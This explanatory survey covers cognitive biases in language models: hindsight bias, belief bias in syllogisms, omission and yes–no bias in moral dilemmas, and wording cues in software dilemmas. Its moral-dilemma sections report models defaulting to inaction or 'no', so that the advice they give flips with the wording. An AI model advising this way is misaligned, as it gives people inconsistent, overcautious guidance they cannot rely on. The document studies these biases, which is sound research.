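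When synthetic problems stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. Gaps were larger on claims made up of several linked statements. Potash had replaced all the names in these claims with invented ones so that models couldn't rely on memory. When the claims described probabilities only in words such as "usually", the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Over all the problems, the average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points.

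Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from inconsistency that persists across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. The persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, whose interval included zero. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM more.

Each linked claim was true only if all its parts were, so these claims also tested how the models judged conjunctions. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to rate the whole claim too high relative to its parts, as in the conjunction fallacy, while Gemini tended to rate it too low. Even language models that are inconsistent therefore do not all make the human error.

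### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was beforehand. An estimate of what one would have predicted should be the same whether or not one knows what happened. Jhang tested this with 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models first estimated each outcome's probability without knowing what happened. In other conversations, they learned that it had happened and then answered one of three questions:

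- how likely it had seemed from the situation alone, with an instruction to set the outcome aside
- the same question without that instruction
- the original question about its probability, to which the answer should now be 100%

| Model | Change when told to set the outcome aside | Further rise without that instruction | Shortfall from 100% on the original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
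| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | 3.9 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | 0.9 | 24.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 49.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | 54.1 | 6.0 |

With the instruction, none of the six models showed hindsight bias on average, and five leaned slightly in the opposite direction. Jhang does not identify a cause. The models might have overcorrected for the outcome, and the use of situations from a public data set might also have affected the results.

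Without the instruction, half the models raised their estimates by about 50 points. This may be a very strong hindsight bias, or the models may have understood the question as asking how likely the outcome was given everything they now knew. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort changed least, but they also gave a probability of only about 75% to an outcome that the prompt said had happened. They may resist hindsight bias partly because they make too little use of the outcome, even when it settles the question.

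Other tasks may give different results. Jhang cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models judged clinical timelines.

### Asking for several estimates

The average of several guesses by one person can be more accurate than a single guess, because some of the errors cancel. Asking models for five weighted estimates had mixed effects on anchoring and was no more reliable in Jhang's other experiments. On the base-rate tables, it raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error from almost zero to 1 point. It had no confirmed effect on the conjunction fallacy. When models had to give the probability of an outcome they knew had happened, it reduced Sonnet's error by 4 points but increased gpt-oss-120b's by 11.

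This is unsurprising for a base-rate problem, which has one correct answer. Once a model has calculated that answer, 8.33%, averaging it with other numbers can only make the result worse. The five estimates also come from a single response, so they are not independent guesses.

In a second preregistered experiment, Jhang compared four ways of asking four models below flagship level, including Qwen3-8B, to solve problems with Bayes' theorem. The average error was 5.1 points when Jhang asked for a direct answer and 0.8 when he asked for the arithmetic step by step. It rose to 7.8 when he asked for several estimates and to 10.5 when he also asked for weights. Using the weights to average the estimates made almost no difference, so the extra error came from asking for the weights.

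Step-by-step instructions don't always help either. On the prose stories, Jhang tried a different template that made the model write down its starting belief, the effect of the evidence and its final estimate. The template reduced Nemotron's average error from 24 to 17 points but increased GPT-4o-mini's from 16 to 25.

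## Belief bias in logical arguments

Logical validity depends on an argument's form, not on whether its premises or conclusion are true. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is.

The usual test uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and three terms. Researchers cross valid and invalid forms with believable and unbelievable conclusions, as in these examples from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

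| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two valid arguments share a form, and so do the two invalid ones. Replacing "roses" with "dogs" shows that the argument about roses is invalid, because the premises stay true but the conclusion, that dogs are flowers, is false. The argument about whales is valid even though one premise is false (not all mammals walk), because if both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true.

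### Telling belief bias from other errors

The three invented models below each judge 75% of arguments correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind of argument.

| Invented model | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 50 | 95 | 40 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
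| C | 95 | 95 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

Model A shows belief bias because it does worse whenever logic and belief conflict. Model B is simply not very good at logic. Model C answers "valid" too readily, regardless of the conclusion's content.

The last column uses a formula from Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)]

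For model A, this is ½ × (35 + 45) = 40 points. Each subtraction compares arguments of equal validity, so a general preference for one answer cancels out.

### Early comparisons with people

In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same bias in models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems in case the models had memorised the old ones, and later gave the new problems to almost a thousand people.

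People and models were all more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with belief. Their main error was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. Most were more sensitive to an argument's form when its conclusion was unbelievable. The bias depended on the difficulty of the task. When they only had to infer from "puddles are bigger than seas" that seas are smaller than puddles, people and models did well, and the content had no significant effect on accuracy.

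Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could show the rule to be false. The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose D, but many choose 3 instead of 7. People do much better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In that version, they check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

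The experiment required choosing exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Overall, people did no better than chance. The slowest 15% of them beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although this difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models. Their mistakes partly differed from people's, since they chose the two cards named in the rule less often.

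This result shows an effect of content but not belief bias in the strict sense, because an arbitrary rule about letters is not unbelievable. The two versions can also involve different tasks, since the drinking problem is to find who is breaking the rule and the card problem is to test whether the rule is true.

Newer models still do better with rules of obligation, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves," than with arbitrary rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) found this difference in all nine models tested. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved all the obligation problems but only 70% of the arbitrary ones, and Qwen3 32B solved 99% and 60% respectively. The two sets of problems differ in both subject matter and wording, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

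Abe and colleagues also asked whether the errors came from looking for cases that confirm the rule or from picking the cards it mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. When the second half of a rule contains "not", the card mentioned there is the one that could break the rule, so matching leads to the correct choice and seeking confirmation does not. For rules that stated obligations, adding "not" raised the rate at which gpt-oss-20b chose the correct second card from 55% to 95%, as matching bias predicts. But the reasoning models showed little sign of matching bias on arbitrary rules, where they made most of their errors.

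### Models of 2025

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. Twelve models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 points.

However, this average is hard to interpret because the sets were unbalanced. Poddar and colleagues counted arguments with made-up words such as "blargs" as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" set were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" set. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the "agree" set and 26% on the "conflict" set, a 52-point gap without any belief bias.

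The last column of this table estimates the gap we would expect from each model's accuracy on valid and invalid arguments if believability made no difference. The estimates come from each model's published precision and recall.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap | Gap expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
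| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking (reasoning) | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −24.6 |

Much of the apparent bias in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-Next could come from a tendency to answer "incorrect". Gemma tends to answer "correct", which may hide an ordinary belief bias, since its gap is less negative than that tendency would produce. The correction for these tendencies is rough and may go too far, because most of the valid arguments lacked a believable conclusion, and a belief-biased model would reject many of them too. The results are clearer for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made almost no errors of any kind and so had little belief bias on these problems.

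Bertolazzi and colleagues used a better-balanced set of 1,280 syllogisms, with terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". They compared the models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the published content effect in points.

| Model and method | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
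|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, direct | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.6 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, direct | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, step by step | 95.3 | 92.5 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 1.4 |

(The published effects for step-by-step answers differ slightly from those the formula gives for these accuracies.)

When they answered without reasoning first, both models showed a strong belief bias. Qwen3 rarely made the main human error, which is to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Its bias came mostly from rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Reasoning before answering nearly removed Qwen3's bias. Because this result compares the same model with and without reasoning, it is stronger evidence that reasoning helps than most of the anchoring studies provide.

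Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help every model this much, and a written explanation can contain the same bias as a direct answer. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) scores each model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus its belief bias, so a perfect model would score 100. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 51 to 82, but Mistral 7B's only from 30 to 34.

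### How plausibility could interfere

Most of the text that models learn to predict is believable. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that using content may help a model predict such text, or that models may copy errors people make in writing. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models seldom encounter valid arguments with false premises in training text. None of these explanations has direct experimental support yet.

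Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, examined how GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, internally processes unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The early layers favour B, which would repeat the first premise. An attention head, a component that moves information between words, then suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt.

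This circuit was necessary for arguments using either letters or real words. It was enough on its own for arguments with letters or true premises, but not for those with false premises such as "All people are blond." Changing an argument's subject, which should not matter, affected the model's preference for the right word only when the argument used real words. Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads carrying world knowledge interfere with the circuit. But completing a sentence is a different task from judging validity, so this may not be how newer models come to reject valid arguments.

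Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a "validity direction" by subtracting a model's average activations for arguments it called invalid from its average activations for arguments it called valid. They computed a "plausibility direction" in the same way from statements the model called true or false. In the two Qwen models, the similarity between these directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two unrelated concepts, the similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could change its validity judgments, and adding the validity direction could change its plausibility judgments.

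Models whose validity and believability directions were more similar tended to show more belief bias. This correlation may partly result from the method, because the researchers grouped arguments by the model's own answers. If a model calls believable arguments valid, its validity direction will also reflect believability. The directions were about as similar when the models reasoned step by step, even though the bias was then much smaller, so the overlap can't fully explain the bias.

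### Reducing the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed the difference between a model's average activations when judging validity and when judging truth, and added this difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5 32B, this reduced the content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable.

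Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also improved accuracy. Adding a fixed adjustment to the activations failed in two of their eight models because it made the model better at valid arguments but worse at invalid ones, or the reverse. They therefore compared each new argument's activations with those of labelled examples, used the closest ones to predict whether the argument was valid, and chose the adjustment to match. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. But the method partly replaces the model's own assessment with a separate classifier's prediction, so the gain doesn't show that the model itself reasons better.

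The fixed adjustment could also do harm elsewhere. It lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on another logic test from 62% to 52%.

Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to predict the activations a model would have if letters replaced the words in an argument, then moved the model's real activations towards the predicted ones. The average score of six models rose from 58 to 97 in English. Although the networks were trained only on English, the adjustment also raised scores from 48 to 86 in six other widely used languages and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Training and test arguments came from the same 24 logical forms, so it is unclear how well this would work on other kinds of argument.

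Another approach is to have something other than the language model judge whether an argument is valid. SemEval, a series of contests for language-processing systems, included a 2026 task on judging the validity of syllogisms regardless of their plausibility. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help translate each syllogism into a standard form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. Their system got a perfect score on the main English task. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a small model translates the argument and a logic prover checks it, so belief bias can still affect the translation but not the check.

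The contest ranked systems by accuracy divided by content effect, a ratio that is very sensitive when the effect is small. Valentino and colleagues used the same kind of ratio. In Qwen2.5 7B, their fixed adjustment raised accuracy by one point and reduced the content effect from 5.4 to 1.0, so the ratio rose from 16 to 94. On a small test set, a few answers could make that much difference. Their measure of content effect also includes any general preference for one answer, so a model that always answered "valid" would have a content effect of 50 without any belief bias.

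### Background knowledge in ordinary conversation

Judging an argument by its conclusion is often sensible in conversation. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise must be false. Someone who hears that whales walk because all mammals walk and whales are mammals therefore has good reason to doubt that all mammals walk. A person who asks whether an argument is good usually wants to know about false premises as well as faulty logic.

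A believable conclusion can even be evidence that an argument is valid, for someone who can't work out its logical form. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the valid arguments people meet have believable conclusions, compared with 60% of the invalid ones. A believable conclusion would multiply the odds of validity by 1.5, raising a 50% probability to 60%.

The errors in these experiments are still errors, because Poddar and colleagues told the models that "correct" meant that the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises and the form contain everything needed to answer that question, so a shortcut based on believability can only help a model that has failed to use them. The models also did not simply mistake the question for one about truth. When answering directly, Qwen2.5 32B accepted 61% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but only 2% of the invalid ones,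 so it was responding to form as well as believability.

The distinction matters most when someone wants an argument checked because they already believe its conclusion. A researcher who asks a model whether a paper's data support a widely accepted claim learns little if the model would approve a bad argument for the same claim.

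## Omission bias and yes–no bias in moral dilemmas

Omission bias is a preference for not acting, even when inaction leads to opposite outcomes in two versions of a case. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for instructions, and the driver must decide whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the driver must decide whether to stop the friend.

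If the driver answers "no", he or she does nothing in either version, but the deer stays alive and in pain in the first, while the killing goes ahead in the second. A driver who thinks the deer should die would answer "yes" and then "no", and one who thinks it should live would answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" to both therefore can't express a view about which outcome is better.

Both answers also contain the word "no", so a model that says "no" to everything would appear to prefer inaction. To separate the two explanations, a test needs questions in which "yes" means doing nothing. The second and fourth questions in this table are invented for that purpose.

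| Question | Prefers inaction | Prefers "no" | Wants the deer to die | Wants it to live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waiting: "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" | no | no | yes | no |
| Friend waiting: "Will you leave the deer as it is?" | yes | no | no | yes |
| Friend about to act: "Will you stop your friend?" | no | no | no | yes |
| Friend about to act: "Will you let your friend go ahead?" | yes | no | yes | no |

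Yes–no bias is a preference for answering "yes" or for answering "no", whatever the answer means in the question. A study that asks each question in only one way can't detect either this bias or omission bias. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two models 1,000 times each whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the lever in 41.5% of runs and never to the push, while o1-mini answered "yes" to the lever in 99.2% and to the push in 40.1%. Since "yes" meant acting in both questions, the difference between the models could reflect a moral view, a tendency to favor acting or a tendency to answer "yes".

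### Models compared with people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for both biases in four studies. The models either advised someone facing a dilemma or answered as a participant would. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, all of which are now old.

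The first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people did. Dolan reports that this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so the preference for inaction was not just rule-following.

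The other nine problems set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people on these problems, but this may be partly due to omission bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

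In the second study, which was preregistered and had 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models again preferred inaction. Most also tended to answer "no", so their decision or advice could reverse depending on the wording. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

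The third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. The average gap between the "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

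Omission bias is a human bias that the models showed more strongly. The models also leaned towards answering "no", a bias that Cheung and colleagues did not find in the people they tested. A researcher looking only for known human biases would have missed this second bias, and one using the models as stand-ins for human participants would have wrongly attributed it to people.

Models also lean towards "no" outside moral dilemmas. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, and found that they tended to say "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the neutral answer options A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

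A lack of knowledge may be one cause of the bias towards "no". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to answer "no" to factual questions when they don't know the answer. Offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduced the bias, while step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), however, found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

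### Where in training the biases arise

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, but the other two did not.

This suggests that the biases come from chatbot training rather than from the text used in pretraining. Centaur strengthens the case because it shows that fine-tuning does not always produce them. Maier told Dolan that the training meant to make the model behave well had caused the biases, and that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect them. A rater who sees one answer at a time cannot know that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been worded differently.

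However, chatbot training includes both instruction tuning and preference training, and comparing the finished chatbot with the pretrained model can't show which of them caused the biases. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would also show no bias, so the comparison depends on how well that model could follow the dilemmas. All three models also belong to one family. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

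### The OMIT benchmark

Cheung and colleagues had only 13 pairs of moral dilemmas, so Lee and colleagues built a larger test. They had GPT-5 rewrite 680 ambiguous scenarios from an existing collection as mirrored pairs like the one about the deer, which gave 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1-mini then answered each pair once under each of five moral philosophies, such as utilitarianism (which judges acts by their consequences) or Kantian ethics (which judges them by rules that everyone could follow).

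They kept a pair only if at least one philosophy consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. This left 218 pairs. Each model answered the two questions in separate conversations, with only "yes" or "no" allowed. If *n* is the number of pairs with two readable answers, the three scores are

omission rate = (pairs answered "no" and "no") / *n*

action rate = (pairs answered "yes" and "yes") / *n*

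consistent rate = (pairs with one "yes" and one "no") / *n*

The three rates add up to 1. The table gives them as percentages.

| Model | Omission rate | Action rate | Consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
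| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model had the lower omission rate. The average omission rate was about 30% on the 218 pairs Lee and colleagues selected but 17% on a random sample of all 657, so the rates for the selected pairs describe contested cases rather than moral questions in general.

Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest omission rate, but it contradicted itself in 29% of pairs, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of its contradictions went in the opposite direction from omission bias. The published rates imply that it answered "yes" to both questions in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 13, a difference far too large to be chance. In the deer example, a model that answers "yes" to both questions would order the killing if the friend was waiting and prevent it if the friend was about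 to act.

Comparing the two rates also helps separate bias from noise, since a model answering at random would say "no" twice about as often as "yes" twice. Lee and colleagues tested five more models, and three clearly prefer "no" by this measure: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 39 "no" pairs against 1 "yes" pair), DeepSeek Chat (48 against 4) and GLM-4.6 (55 against 5). Grok 4.3 contradicted itself more often than Claude, but in no clear direction (26 against 32). GPT-4o had few contradictions of either kind (13 against 19).

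Each consistent pair of answers contains one "yes" and one "no", so the omission rate minus the action rate equals the share of "no" among all the model's answers minus the share of "yes". For Gemma 3 12B, the difference is 54 points, which means 77% of its answers were "no". A weakness of the benchmark is that inaction is always the "no" answer, as in the first and third rows of the deer table, so the omission rate may include some yes–no bias. Some overlap is likely, because Cheung and colleagues found both biases in models of the same generation as several of these.

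### Prompting remedies

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts that asked for more than a direct answer. The table gives the average rates for the eight models, in per cent.

| Prompt | Omission rate | Action rate | Consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Reason step by step | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
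| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning halved the omission rate, but the action rate more than doubled, so consistency improved by only 8 points. Of 517 cases in which a model had answered "no" twice, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to "yes" twice. Those 73 account for only about half the rise in the action rate, so the rest must have come from pairs that the models had answered consistently before.

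Asking models to state a principle first helped most of them. The average omission rate was higher with this prompt than with step-by-step reasoning only because Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 49% to 90%. Without that model, both prompts average about 11%.

The last two prompts made omission bias worse. With the prompt to imagine the reversed case, Gemini 2.0 Flash's omission rate rose from 6% to 68%. Both prompts ask for a tentative answer first, and Lee and colleagues suggest that models commit to inaction and then rationalise it. This explanation fits the results, but the prompts differ in other ways too, so running the same prompt without the tentative answer would test it better.

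### Doing and allowing

Many moral philosophers hold that causing a harm is worse than allowing the same harm to happen. On this view, a driver could reasonably refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to interfere with a friend who has decided to kill it, so answering "no" to both questions would be a considered moral position.

A simple model shows how far this defence goes. Let *v* be how much better it is for the deer to die quickly than to live on in pain, with a negative number if dying is worse. Let *d* be the extra moral cost of bringing an outcome about instead of allowing it, and suppose that *d* is zero or more and the same in both versions. The driver should then

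- have the friend kill the deer only if *v* > *d*
- stop the friend only if −*v* > *d*

If *d* is 3 and *v* is 2, neither condition holds, and the right answer is "no" both times. If *d* is still 3 but *v* is 5, the driver should order the killing in the first version and allow it in the second. For a strict utilitarian, *d* is zero, so answering "no" twice makes sense only if the two outcomes are equally good.

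The distinction can therefore justify answering "no" to both versions only when the outcomes are close in value. Many cases in OMIT could be close, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which moral philosophies disagree. They assumed that anyone applying a philosophy consistently would favour the same outcome in both versions. That is true of a utilitarian but not of someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it, so some of the answers they count as biased may be defensible. They do say that the omission rate doesn't imply that acting or not acting is morally better.

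However, the defence doesn't justify answering "yes" to both questions, because *v* and −*v* can't both be greater than *d*. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 23% action rate is therefore an inconsistency on either view. The defence is also weaker when the agent set the default. In another OMIT scenario, someone short of money owes a debt to a rich relative. In one version, the question is whether to start the repayment, and in the other, it is whether to cancel a transfer the person has already scheduled. Letting a transfer you scheduled go through is hardly just allowing something to happen, so a person who would neither start the repayment nor cancel the transfer needs another reason.

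A researcher could test the defence by making one outcome much better than the other. If a model answers "no" twice because it gives weight to the difference between doing and allowing harm, at least one answer should then change to "yes", whereas a model that is simply biased toward inaction, or toward the word "no", would still answer "no" both times.

### The effect of "yes" and "no" alone

The distinction between doing and allowing can't explain the roommate example. The call is already under way, and the choice is between the same two actions, whether the question is "do you leave?" or "do you stay?". Answering "no" to both means deciding to stay when asked the first question and to leave when asked the second, which no moral theory recommends.

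Whether two "no" answers conflict depends on the wording of the question. A person can consistently answer "no" when asked whether it would be wrong to leave and "no" when asked whether it would be wrong to stay, because both may be permissible. 404 Media describes some of the Reddit questions in roughly this form. But the human participants could have read the questions this way too, and their answers moved by less than 5 points.

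*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) isolated the effect of the words "yes" and "no" in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas taken mostly from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Otherwise identical prompts asked either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" about the same act. The score is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers, averaged over the two questions, so a model that gave opposite answers would score zero.

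Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", which means it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The order of the options caused part of this, since the score averaged over both orders was −0.70, or about 85% "no".

Someone who is neutral about an act could honestly answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of it and when asked whether they oppose it. Huang's main reply is that the preference nearly disappeared when the model answered "A" for yes and "B" for no. A neutral model should have chosen "B" both times, so Sonnet 4.5's preference was apparently for the word "no". Models were also rarely neutral in free-text answers, 97.5% of which committed to one course of action.

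Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no preference between the words "yes" and "no", but when letters stood for them, it chose the affirmative answer about 71% of the time. This effect became indistinguishable from zero when Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with full questions about the two courses of action, in the style of Cheung and colleagues. It may therefore come more from those two verbs than from a general tendency to say yes. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that option labels can change moral answers in other ways too.

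Reasoning before answering moved Sonnet 4.5's score towards zero by 0.70 and Claude Opus 5's by 0.28. But GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 with a little reasoning, a new lean towards "yes". Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

To avoid yes–no bias, Huang lets the model state its decision in its own words and has a second model record which course it chose. Two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers. The decisions also correlated with the first model's ratings of the same options on numerical scales, typically at 0.87. This method removes "yes" and "no" from the question, but it would not remove omission bias. A model writing freely about the deer could still favor inaction, leaving the friend waiting in one version and letting the friend go ahead in the other.

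## How prompt wording and option order bring a bias in

A prompt can sway a model through a cue, a phrase that favours one option without changing the relevant facts. Layout can also sway it, including the order of the options and whether they are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "A" and "B". The standard of invariance requires a model's answer to stay the same when only the cue or layout changes.

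### Biasing cues in software decisions

*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE-SWE, a test built from dilemmas that software engineers face. Each dilemma has two options, one of which is better engineering practice. It comes in a plain version and a version with a cue that favours the worse option. The cues cover eight biases, including anchoring, framing and the bandwagon effect.

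In one pair, a developer asks which of two testing strategies to use. The biased version mentions that the "shallow" strategy has always worked well in the developer's experience, and the plain version does not. The cue is meant to trigger confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. A model that recommends the shallow strategy only when the cue is present has changed its decision, and sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the decision changes.

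To check that the two versions call for the same reasoning, Sovrano and colleagues had a model translate both into Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and rules. The two programs share a set of rules that express good practice. A pair stayed in the test only if both programs reached the same decision in the same number of steps. The researchers wrote 16 pairs by hand and used three models to expand these to about 2,400. Experts reviewed a sample of 120 and approved almost all the dilemmas, but 12% of the programs did not match the text.

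The Prolog check also depends on which rules the program contains. If no rule mentions past experience, the program treats a strategy's record as irrelevant, although a good record is some evidence for the strategy.

The test covered six small or inexpensive models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Average sensitivity ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias. In the hindsight dilemmas, a developer asks whether a past decision was appropriate "regardless of the outcome", and the biased version reveals that things went badly afterwards.

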